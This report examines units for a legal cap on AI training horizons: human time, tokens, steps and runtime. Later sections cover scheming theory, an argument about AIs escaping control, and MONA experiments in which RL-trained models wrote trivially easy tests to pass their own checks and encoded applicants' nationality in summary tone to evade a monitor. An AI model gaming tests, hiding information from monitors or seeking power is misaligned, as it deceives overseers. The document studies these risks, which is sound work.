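The result would be less clear in practice, because the times in the sample contain errors too. Suppose every task in the set truly takes six hours. With METR's spread and four successful attempts per task, about 23% of the sample would average more than eight hours, and the inspector would find about 115 false violations. A regulator could allow a certain share of tasks to exceed the limit, or act only on times well above it, but either approach would let through some tasks that are truly too long.

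Many training tasks are probably variations on a template, which would reduce the cost further. If a developer had generated 100,000 tasks from 2,000 templates, timing one task per template would cost $6.4 million. This works only if all the tasks from a template take people about the same time, which would not be true of a template that produces crossword puzzles of many sizes.

### Estimates by experts and language models

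Asking experts for estimates would cost a small fraction as much as timing attempts. If an expert needs half an hour to read a task and judge its length, 100,000 estimates would cost $5 million at the same wage. But the estimates would be less accurate than a single timed attempt, with the factor-of-four error that METR found. Averaging several independent estimates would reduce the random part of the error, but if the experts all overlook the same difficulty, their estimates will all be too low.

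METR's comparison also covers only tasks that someone later finished. It doesn't show how accurate the estimates are where they are most needed, such as for tasks that every baseliner failed or that nobody wanted to attempt.

A language model could estimate times for even less, and AI companies already do this with their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to study the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used that time as a proxy for difficulty. OpenAI describes its measurement efforts as preliminary. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, which weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

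These examples of use are not evidence of accuracy. A regulator could test a language model the way METR tested its experts, by asking it to estimate how long tasks take and comparing its estimates with the times people have already recorded. The tasks would have to be private, because otherwise the model might have seen the times in its training data. About 85% of METR's suite is private, but a few hundred test tasks may not resemble a developer's training set.

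Timing people on a random sample of the training set would be a better check. If people timed 500 tasks and the model's estimates were, on average, two thirds of the measured times, the developer could multiply all 100,000 estimates by 1.5. This would remove the average bias with little work beyond timing the sample. Errors on individual tasks would remain, and the correction might be wrong for kinds of work that the sample missed.

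Prices could also provide estimates, since the fee for a freelance programming job should roughly reflect the hours it takes. METR considers fees a decent proxy for hours, but notes that they did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance jobs. METR does not know why. Fees might be a poor guide to hours, which would be a problem for measuring the unit. It is also possible that hours are a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs, which would be a problem with the unit itself.

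### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The companies' own figures show how much an hour count can depend on its source. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same report found that, among tasks whose outcome a classifier could determine, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

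In November, OpenAI published a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI, it estimates how often agents finish delegated research tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better task selection may explain part of the improvement.

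METR's curve can convert these rates to horizons. If the typical task length in each group is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, and the March figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizon is far outside the range of the data.

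They are nevertheless close to those in a critique of METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of this gap arises because the companies' agents were not the strongest models on the index. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

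Errors in human time alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. OpenAI's estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about 33 relative to the benchmark's, all in the same direction, whereas most of METR's expert estimates are within a factor of four. Differences in the work probably explain more of the gap. Unlike METR's tasks, the work researchers delegate may depend on unwritten knowledge or have no agreed test of success. METR has found gaps as large as this between fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models saw the screen poorly.

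Agents' success rates also vary widely by task within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Impossible tasks could also account for some of the gap, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate cannot be done, because a file is missing or the idea does not work, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent has an 80% horizon of any length. METR describes the same effect in benchmarks, where every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero if faulty tasks held success rates to 98%.

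Because of this gap, a cap chosen from one set of tasks may have quite a different effect on another. From Naam's benchmark estimate, a legislator might consider eight hours a modest limit, well within what the best models do reliably. But on OpenAI's internal work, agents in October failed about two thirds of the time on tasks of four to eight hours. An eight-hour cap would leave developers plenty of difficult work of that kind to train on, if they could find a way to score it.

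## How does human time compare with tokens, steps and runtime as a unit?

Human task time is a property of the task, so a developer can assign it before any model tries the task. A developer can measure token counts, step counts and wall-clock runtime only after a model has made an attempt, and all three vary from one attempt to the next. One attempt at the leap-year repair might take 15 steps to find the fault and another might take 60.

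Developers can still know in advance what a law based on an attempt's length allows, because the law can set a maximum. The harness automatically counts tokens, steps or runtime during the episode and stops it at the limit, as in METR's tests. Human task time can't be used to stop a run this way, because nothing in the run shows when a person would have reached the eighth hour. Someone has to estimate or measure that time for each task, with the errors described earlier.

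A token limit can train the model to use fewer tokens. Suppose the limit is 250,000 tokens and an attempt that reaches it scores 0. Correct attempts then pass only if they are brief enough, so training makes brief ones more common. By the end of training, the model may fit work into 250,000 tokens that needed 400,000 at the start. The same legal limit would then allow tasks that take humans longer.

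*The Horizon Gap* separates three properties that researchers often confuse. A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment that it requires. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available later. Each can be long while the others are short. A harness can take a model with a short context through thousands of steps by summarising earlier work, so a legal limit on context length would not limit the length of an episode.

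The survey also distinguishes an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction with a user or a controlling program. One session may contain many episodes, and one episode may span several sessions if the system saves its state between them. A cap on session length would therefore still allow long episodes.

### Episode lengths in published training

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys research on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an attempt earned its score. The survey, which dates from April 2026 and was revised to cover work up to the end of July, gives typical episode lengths for RL on several well-known sets of tasks. A turn is one complete reply by the model plus any response from its environment, so it corresponds to an environment step.

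| Tasks | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar maths contests | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld and WebShop (simulated household and shopping tasks) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (faults in real software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
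| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In 2022 and 2023, when developers mainly used RL to make chatbots more helpful, a typical episode was a single reply of about 500 tokens. The longest episodes in the table are about 2,000 times as long. The table gives rough ranges from published research, and AI companies may train on longer episodes in private.

Steps and tokens give similar limits for some tasks and very different ones for others. In one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,050 tokens per turn. At that rate, 100 turns use about 205,000 tokens, so caps of 100 steps and 250,000 tokens would stop an episode at nearly the same point. On maths problems, a 100-step cap would never stop an episode, because the whole episode is one turn however long the model reasons.

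Adding a column for human time would be hard. *The Horizon Gap* checked about fifteen well-known sets of agent tasks and found that only one, GAIA, reported clear human completion times for each level of difficulty. The original papers for SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld give no human times. Developers who train on such tasks would have logs of tokens and turns from the first day of a cap, but they would have to commission measurements of human time.

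### Which tokens count

The software that runs a model counts the tokens the model reads and writes, usually because the developer or customer pays for them. A law would have to specify which tokens count, because a language model normally receives the whole transcript again at every turn. In the SWE-bench setup above, if each of the 64 turns added the same amount of text, the model would read one portion at the first turn, two at the second, and so on up to 64. That adds up to 2,080 portions of about 2,050 tokens each, or 4.3 million tokens, although the finished transcript has only 131,000. A cap of 250,000 tokens would therefore allow the episode only if it applied to the finished transcript rather than to everything the model read.

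The law would also have to decide whether reading counts as much as writing. If it does, a task that requires the model to find one setting in a technical manual of 240,000 tokens would use almost the whole allowance on reading alone. Counting only written tokens would avoid this, but it would exempt a task in which the model reads hundreds of long documents and writes a short conclusion. The developer knows the length of the supplied material before training, but not how much the model will write.

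Even with these rules settled, the token count for a given task can change a lot. *The Horizon Gap* describes a comparison of agents on tasks that involve retrieving and processing data with software tools. Agents that made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were just as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and they used between a third and a half as many tokens. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, and a developer can change the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so that the same sentence takes fewer tokens.

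A limit of 250,000 tokens would probably allow longer tasks each year as models came to need fewer tokens for the same work. A regulator could lower the limit from time to time, but would need to know how much of the drop in token use came from terser writing and how much from easier tasks. Human task time doesn't change as models use fewer tokens. If a later model repairs the leap-year fault in 5,000 tokens where its predecessor needed 30,000, the task still counts as one hour.

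### How much fits in one step

The harness sends each command and receives each reply, so it can count steps exactly. But the count depends on how much a single command may do. In the leap-year repair, the model might list the program's files, open one and run the program in three separate steps, or it might put all three instructions on one line and use one step. A model that always combined three commands this way would finish a 40-step repair in 14 steps. Some research systems go further and have the model write its actions as a program, which the harness runs as a whole.

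This is a problem for the definition in *The Horizon Gap*, which treats the number of steps as a property of the task, whatever system attempts it. The definition works well for a board game like noughts and crosses, which lasts at most nine moves whoever plays it, because the rules fix what counts as a move. Computer work has no such rules. A law could supply them by listing the permitted commands for each kind of task, but the list would need updating whenever developers introduced new tools.

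Researchers define actions differently. Zhang explains that work on mathematical reasoning usually treats each token as an action, while work on agents often treats a complete reply as one. A proof of 200,000 tokens in a single reply is 200,000 actions under the first definition and one under the second. Turn-PPO, a method in the survey that uses complete replies, trained more stably than token-based versions on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Zhang does not conclude that a complete reply is the right unit everywhere.

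Steps also differ in importance, but a step cap counts them all equally. In Zhang's account, an agent's actions include choosing a strategy, choosing a tool, recovering from an error and tidying the output's format. Only a few are likely to decide whether the attempt succeeds, and it is often impossible to tell which until afterwards.

Delegation also makes the step count depend on which logs are included. If an agent uses one command to hand part of its work to a second agent, which then takes 80 steps, the first agent's log shows one step and the two logs together show 81. This design is common. Coordination among agents is the largest single topic in *The Horizon Gap*, with 338 of its 1,547 papers.

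### Osogami's limit on autonomous steps

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami proposes a legal limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. The limit is meant to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Osogami thinks developers can recognise and exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of actions optimised by an agent is safe.

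Osogami would keep training compute as one part of regulation, since it predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well. But much of an agent's ability to reason comes from computation it does while running, such as searching through many possible plans, and training compute doesn't measure that computation.

Osogami also rejects limiting the compute an agent uses while running. Researchers know less about how ability grows with running compute, and the relation depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other, which makes it more likely that one copy will find a dangerous shortcut. An agent may also store its results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends. Finally, an agent that keeps learning can search at length for a good sequence of reasoning steps, then train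 its own model to produce the result at once, keeping the ability while using far less compute. This objection also applies to counting actions, because a model can learn to write one script that replaces ten commands.

In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. For example, a regulator may allow 100 actions once experience with sequences of up to 99 provides that evidence, and 101 once agents have a good record at 100.

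Osogami gives a mathematical reason. Suppose an unknown function *g* measures the danger of a sequence, and a sequence is acceptable if *g* is zero or less. Suppose also that *g* differs between any two sequences by at most the distance between them. If *g* is −1 or less for some sequence, then *g* is at most 0 for every sequence within a distance of 1, which makes them all acceptable.

The result depends on what "distance" means. Osogami suggests using the difference in length, but then two sequences of equal length would be at distance zero and would have to be equally dangerous, which is plainly false. The argument works better if distance is the number of actions that must be added, removed or changed to turn one sequence into the other. Any sequence of 100 actions is then at distance 1 from its own first 99, and the rule requires evidence that all sequences of 99 are safe.

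That evidence would be hard to get. Even with only ten possible actions, there are 10^99 sequences of 99, so the evidence would have to come from the small sample that agents have produced. Osogami shares Cohen's worry about agents that recognise a test, and adds that an agent may behave harmlessly until a date when it is already in general use. A clean record at *T* − 1 would be weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

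The rule would also raise the limit slowly. If a regulator added one action a week, going from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 weeks, or more than 17 years. Osogami expects and intends the approach to slow the growth of agents' autonomy.

Under the proposal, a developer would file with a regulator the set of actions the agent may take without supervision, the longest sequence it may take before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit, and companies that broke the rule would face penalties. The count could include only actions with a real effect outside the agent, such as a call to another program or a message to a person, and leave out tokens and internal reasoning.

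For agents that work together, Osogami would combine their actions into a single graph and limit its size. Two agents that each take 60 actions toward a shared goal would together count as taking 120. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without a common controller.

Osogami's rule governs how people use an agent, regardless of how its developer trained it. A developer could train a model by RL on episodes of 1,000 steps and then release it with a limit of 100. The release would comply with the rule, even though the training had rewarded the model for effects hundreds of steps away. A horizon cap would forbid that training. A legislator could apply the same gradual method to a horizon cap, and allow training on *T*-step episodes once models trained on shorter ones had a good record. But the evidence would then have to concern what models learn from training, rather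 than whether an agent in use has caused harm.

### Runtime, waiting and parallel agents

Runtime is the easiest unit to understand, but it depends the most on things other than the task. A model that writes 56 tokens a second needs about an hour for 200,000 tokens. On hardware ten times as fast, the same reply takes six minutes. An episode also takes longer if the data centre is busy and the model has to wait.

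Waiting can make up most of an episode. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026), a summary by the software vendor ZenML of a talk by the AI company General Reasoning, describes RL episodes that could last for days or weeks and leave expensive chips idle while training waits for the result. A law could exclude waiting from runtime, as it could from human time, but a three-day experiment would then count as a few minutes.

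Running agents in parallel shortens the clock time without reducing the work. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes FormaTheoria, an AI system that translates mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The system worked on independent parts of a proof at the same time, which was 4.2 times as fast as working on them one after another. At that rate, a project that takes 24 hours in parallel would take about 100 hours in sequence, so a 24-hour cap would allow only the parallel run.

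The largest project of this kind shows how far runtime and human time can diverge. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, Axiom announced that its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a version in the proof-checking language Lean, with about 43.1 million lines of code. This human-directed project was not an RL episode, but it gives real figures for very long work.

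Axiom's runtime for the whole classification was 24 days, or 576 hours. Nobody has measured how long people would need for the same job, but the Chinese report mentions that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is only one part of the classification. If they had all worked full time, that would be 90 years of labour, or about 180,000 hours. Even if they spent only a tenth of their time on it, the total would be 18,000 hours, more than 30 times Axiom's runtime.

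The 24 days also depend on the number of agents. If 50 agents had worked throughout, they would have done 1,200 days of work, so a single agent might have needed more than three years. With more agents, the project might have taken a week. The human time for the job would be the same however many agents worked on it.

Human time is also hard to apply here, because it is unclear whether the classification is one task. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues divide the project into 100 milestones in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Different people could work on many of these at once, as the original mathematicians did, but later results rely on earlier ones, so METR's rule about splitting work does not clearly settle the question.

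In a second example, Anthropic's model Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received a five-year grant for a human project that aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s. A runtime cap of two weeks would allow Claude's project and forbid Axiom's, while any plausible cap in human time would forbid both.

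### Five tasks under four caps

The table applies four caps to five training tasks. All the tasks and their figures are invented. Each task is a single episode.

| Task | Human time (cap: 8 hours) | Steps (cap: 100) | Tokens (cap: 250,000) | Runtime (cap: 24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repair a series of linked bugs | 6 hours: passes | 150: fails | 200,000: passes | 45 minutes: passes |
| B. Write a long proof in one reply | 40 hours: fails | 1: passes | 200,000: passes | 1 hour: passes |
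| C. Start a training run and read the result | 1 hour of work: passes | 10: passes | 20,000: passes | 72 hours: fails |
| D. Answer 1,000 unrelated one-minute questions | 1 minute each: passes; 16.7 hours in total: fails | 1,000: fails | 500,000: fails | 2 hours: passes |
| E. Run a simulated shop for a year, scored on final profit | 5 hours: passes | 365: fails | 300,000: fails | 3 hours: passes |

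Every task passes at least one cap and fails at least one. The step cap is the strictest on this list, since three tasks fail it, but it is also the only one that doesn't limit the proof in task B, because the model could reason for ten times as long and still take one step. The step and token caps give the same result on every task except A. If the questions in D count separately, the human time and runtime caps each forbid only one task, but not the same one.

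Several of these results would change under a different convention for the same task. In task A, a model that combined its commands in pairs would take 75 steps and pass. Task A's human time is also so close to the limit that ordinary measurement error could put it on the wrong side. That is much less likely for task B, at 40 hours. If the person's waiting counted as well as the work, task C would take 73 hours of human time and fail.

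Whether task D passes the step and token caps depends on where the episode begins and ends. As a single episode, it exceeds both because they count the total across all its questions. If the developer made each question its own episode, each would have one step, about 500 tokens and seven seconds of runtime, and would pass every cap. Task D passes the human-time cap either way, because it is a one-minute task under METR's rule. Human time is therefore less sensitive than the other units to how a developer packages unrelated work, as long as someone has correctly judged that the work is unrelated.

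Task E would fit under the token cap if the model planned ahead and revised only when necessary, which could cut its use from 300,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 150,000. Real tests of this kind can be much longer. In Vending-Bench, which *The Horizon Gap* describes, a model manages a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens, 80 times the cap. General Reasoning's Kelly Bench has a model bet on a full year of football matches and measures its profit.

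In such tasks, the simulator sets how fast time passes. A person could play through the 365 days of task E in five hours, and the model takes three hours. None of the four units measures the simulated year, even though the final score can reward stock that the model orders in January and sells in December.

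## Does human task time track the incentive to plan ahead?

Human task time tracks the incentive to plan ahead only loosely. Long tasks give training more opportunity to reward planning, but the developer decides how much a late reward counts for an early action, and that decision doesn't change how long the task takes a person.

Training gives a model an incentive to plan ahead when it reinforces an action for an effect that occurs after the action but before scoring. The script that the model writes at step 3 of the leap-year repair is an example.

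### How far back a reward reaches

RL researchers express the value of future rewards as a discounted return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of RL for language models, define the return after step *t* as

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

*R*ₜ₊₁ is the reward that directly follows the action, *R*ₜ₊₂ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it directly follows the action, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. When γ is below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough horizon of 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, because the weights shrink gradually. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps later has a weight of 0.37.

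Suppose a developer trains a model on a task of 1,000 steps, with a single reward of 1 after the last step. That reward has a weight of γ^999 for the first action.

| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon | Weight of the final reward for the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole episode | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1 step | 0 |

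If a skilled person needs 20 hours for the task, its human time is 20 hours in every row. An eight-hour cap would forbid all five versions, even though in the last one the first action gets no credit for the final result. The other three units would not distinguish the versions either, because every row has the same number of steps and, at the start of training, the same number of tokens and the same runtime.

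If the episode offers no other reward, a weight of 0.00004 on the final result still favours first actions that lead to success, although the signal may be too faint to learn from. The discount matters most when an early action means sacrificing reward. With γ at 0.99, a model scores better by taking an immediate reward of 0.001 than by giving it up for certain success at step 1,000, even though the success would be worth a thousand times as much with γ at 1.

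Yang and colleagues report that developers of language models commonly set γ to 1 because episodes have a finite length. The simple training method described earlier has the same effect, since it gives every token in an attempt the same weight. When γ is 1, a final reward counts in full toward the first step, however long the episode is. Episode length is therefore a reasonable guide to how far ahead training can reward planning, though it would be less reliable if developers started to discount future rewards.

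They could easily do so. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, explains that the discount factor was classically part of the environment but is now often a setting that developers choose, partly because a value below 1 tends to make neural network training more stable. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues also stress in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) that the designer chooses how far ahead an RL agent plans. In their example, a self-driving car with too short a planning horizon may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead. The paper recommends that developers document this choice so that outsiders can examine it.

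Even the discount factor means little until the developer says what counts as a step, which may be a token or, as in *Turn-PPO* (2025), a complete reply. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its discount per turn. A γ of 0.99 per token gives a rough horizon of 100 tokens, or a few sentences, while the same γ per turn gives about 205,000 tokens if each turn has about 2,050 tokens, as in the SWE-bench example.

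Experiments confirm that changing the discount factor, γ, changes what models learn from the same task. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes about log2(50), or 5.6, guesses. With smaller values of γ, the model learned to use fewer turns and came close to this figure. Yet γ does not affect how long a person would need for the game. A shorter rough horizon also need not mean worse planning, because the model saved turns by finding a better strategy.

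In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with a mild discount gave shorter answers than models trained without one and were just as accurate. When the discount was too strong, training favoured short answers even when they were less likely to succeed.

### Carlsmith's two kinds of episode

The literature on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later, also distinguishes the length of an episode from the reach of its reward. *Two concepts of an "episode"* (Carlsmith, 2023), part of the report *Scheming AIs*, separates the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the developer has decided to call an episode and that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after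 an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise.

Carlsmith gives an upper limit for the incentivized episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the model can depend on anything that happens later. It can be far shorter than the intuitive episode. In the 1,000-step task with γ at 0.99, the intuitive episode is 1,000 steps long, but rewards more than a few hundred steps after an action have almost no effect on how strongly training reinforces it. The incentivized episode can also be longer than the intuitive one, since some training methods reward a model for effects in later episodes.

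A horizon cap is meant to limit the incentivized episode, which is how far ahead training pushes the model to look. An inspector can more easily measure the intuitive episode, because the harness records where an attempt starts and stops. To measure the incentivized episode, the inspector would need to examine the training method. Carlsmith recommends doing this and running experiments, and warns against assuming that the two kinds of episode are the same.

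A model can learn goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could instead learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, and might score just as well. The incentivized episode would still be ten minutes, because a model that ignored everything after the tenth minute would lose no reward.

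One reader objected that the concept is confused, and that in at least one case Carlsmith should conclude that something is rare rather than impossible by definition. Carlsmith concedes that the boundary is hard to draw precisely. A model with a goal that reaches beyond the episode might even earn more reward within it, for instance because the goal is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins.

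Rewards based on predictions are a harder problem for a cap. Suppose a model proposes a plan for a company, and an expert immediately scores it by forecasting the company's profit in five years. If the forecast were perfect, training on it would change the model in exactly the same way as waiting five years and training on the real profit. Carlsmith leaves such forecasts out of the definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that they could produce models that optimise over long periods despite short episodes. A person might write the plan in four hours, and the model might write it in a single reply, so a cap in any of the four units could allow the task.

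### The time-bound argument

Limiting how late a reward can arrive might remove the incentive for scheming. In the post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that if rewards depend only on an AI's visible behaviour, the AI will come to want to escape control whenever it is confident of not getting caught. A commenter, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, replied that any reward depends on actions over some bounded time, *T*, so training should make an AI want to seek power secretly only insofar as this increases its reward within *T*. The commenter thought *T* was still too small for secret power-seeking to do that.

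Suppose an agent could gain control of its own scoring system, but only after three weeks of hidden preparation. If training scores each attempt after one week, the preparation takes effort without raising the score, but if it scores each attempt after a month, the gain in score can outweigh the effort. A cap that kept *T* below three weeks would remove this particular incentive.

Byrnes, who was mainly concerned with future systems that learn more like the human brain, replied that no *T* connects the length of such a system's plans to its training history. His example was his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The first commenter described planned safeguards against scheming and did not claim that the time bound ruled it out, but objected that Byrnes's argument supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Another participant expected *T* to grow to a year or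 even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long-term memory and are hard to break into smaller ones.

For a horizon cap, it matters that *T* runs from an action to the reward that depends on it. The argument does not use the time a person would need for the same work. In the earlier example of a model that starts a training run and reads the result, the work would take a person one hour, but the reward for the first decision arrives three days later.

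### Which week does Shah mean?

Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, speaking only for himself. He agreed that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them. But he expected them to use RL on trajectories (complete records of an attempt) that last "a week or a month at most", not a year. By default, such a system should learn to cheat where this would raise its score after a week, or however long the episode is. That is very different from having a goal ambitious enough to give the system a reason to take over the world, which Shah thinks would need a much longer horizon.

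In his summary of the episode, the host Robert Wiblin gives a shorter limit, "over a week at most", and presents it as what developers do now. In the transcript, Shah tentatively describes what he expects in the future and allows for a month. He also thinks it plausible that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but he doesn't think people should expect this by default.

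Shah never says which unit the week is in, and the possible readings differ widely. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Suppose a model works five times as fast as a person:

- If the week is a person's working week of 40 hours, the model finishes in eight hours.
- If it is a week of continuous runtime, or 168 hours, the model does work that would take a person 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.
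- If it is a week inside a simulation, it could pass in minutes. In the simulated shop from the previous section, where a year takes three hours, a week takes about three and a half minutes.

Runtime is the most natural reading, because Shah describes the score an AI gets "after a week" and contrasts it with trajectories that last a year. This reading also suits his argument as long as the agent acts in the real world. An agent trying to take power would have to wait for people to reply, money to move and equipment to arrive, and a faster model cannot speed up all of these. Most of the benefits of such a plan would therefore come too late to affect a score given after a week.

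Limiting runtime to a week gives much less protection in a simulation. A developer could simulate years of competition between companies in a few days and reward a model only for its position at the end. The model would have an incentive to make early sacrifices to gain power much later in the simulation, even though every episode would fit within Shah's week. The short runtime would not prevent the model from transferring this habit to the real world, though something else might.

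Shah's estimate may also become outdated as models work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, that may act for "hours, days, or even weeks" and often keeps trying where earlier models gave up. These durations are for the model in use, so they don't show how long its training episodes were.

### How MONA shortens the incentive without shortening the task

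A developer can also keep a long task and remove most of the incentive to plan across its steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL favours the action with the highest sum of immediate and later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

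where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. In terms of the discounted return, γ is 0 and the horizon is one step.

Under ordinary RL, the script at step 3 of the leap-year repair earns credit from the hidden tests after step 40. Under MONA, a reviewer would see that the model plans to reproduce the fault before repairing it and would reward step 3 immediately, and the hidden test results would not change that reward. With either method, the repair would take a person an hour and the model forty steps. Under MONA, the model could still learn to work towards a distant result, but only through steps whose value the reviewer can foresee.

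An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could get the agent a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary RL, an agent acting at step *i* has this incentive over the state of the environment and the rewards at step *i* and every later step. Under MONA, they prove, the incentive covers only the state and the two parts of the reward at step *i*. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but it gains nothing by preparing to cheat later.

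The researchers looked for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high score in a way its designers did not want. Their first two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model on tasks with only two steps. Both methods received the same rewards, but ordinary RL also gave the first step credit for the reward after the second.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Over ten training runs, ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. These programs scored well in training but badly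 on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower training scores but better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first wrote a summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in 100%. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

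Over five runs, the MONA models reached about that level, and the models trained with ordinary RL exceeded it. Both kinds kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary models' performance fell sharply, while the MONA models' stayed the same. The ordinary models had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, a model summarised the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one.

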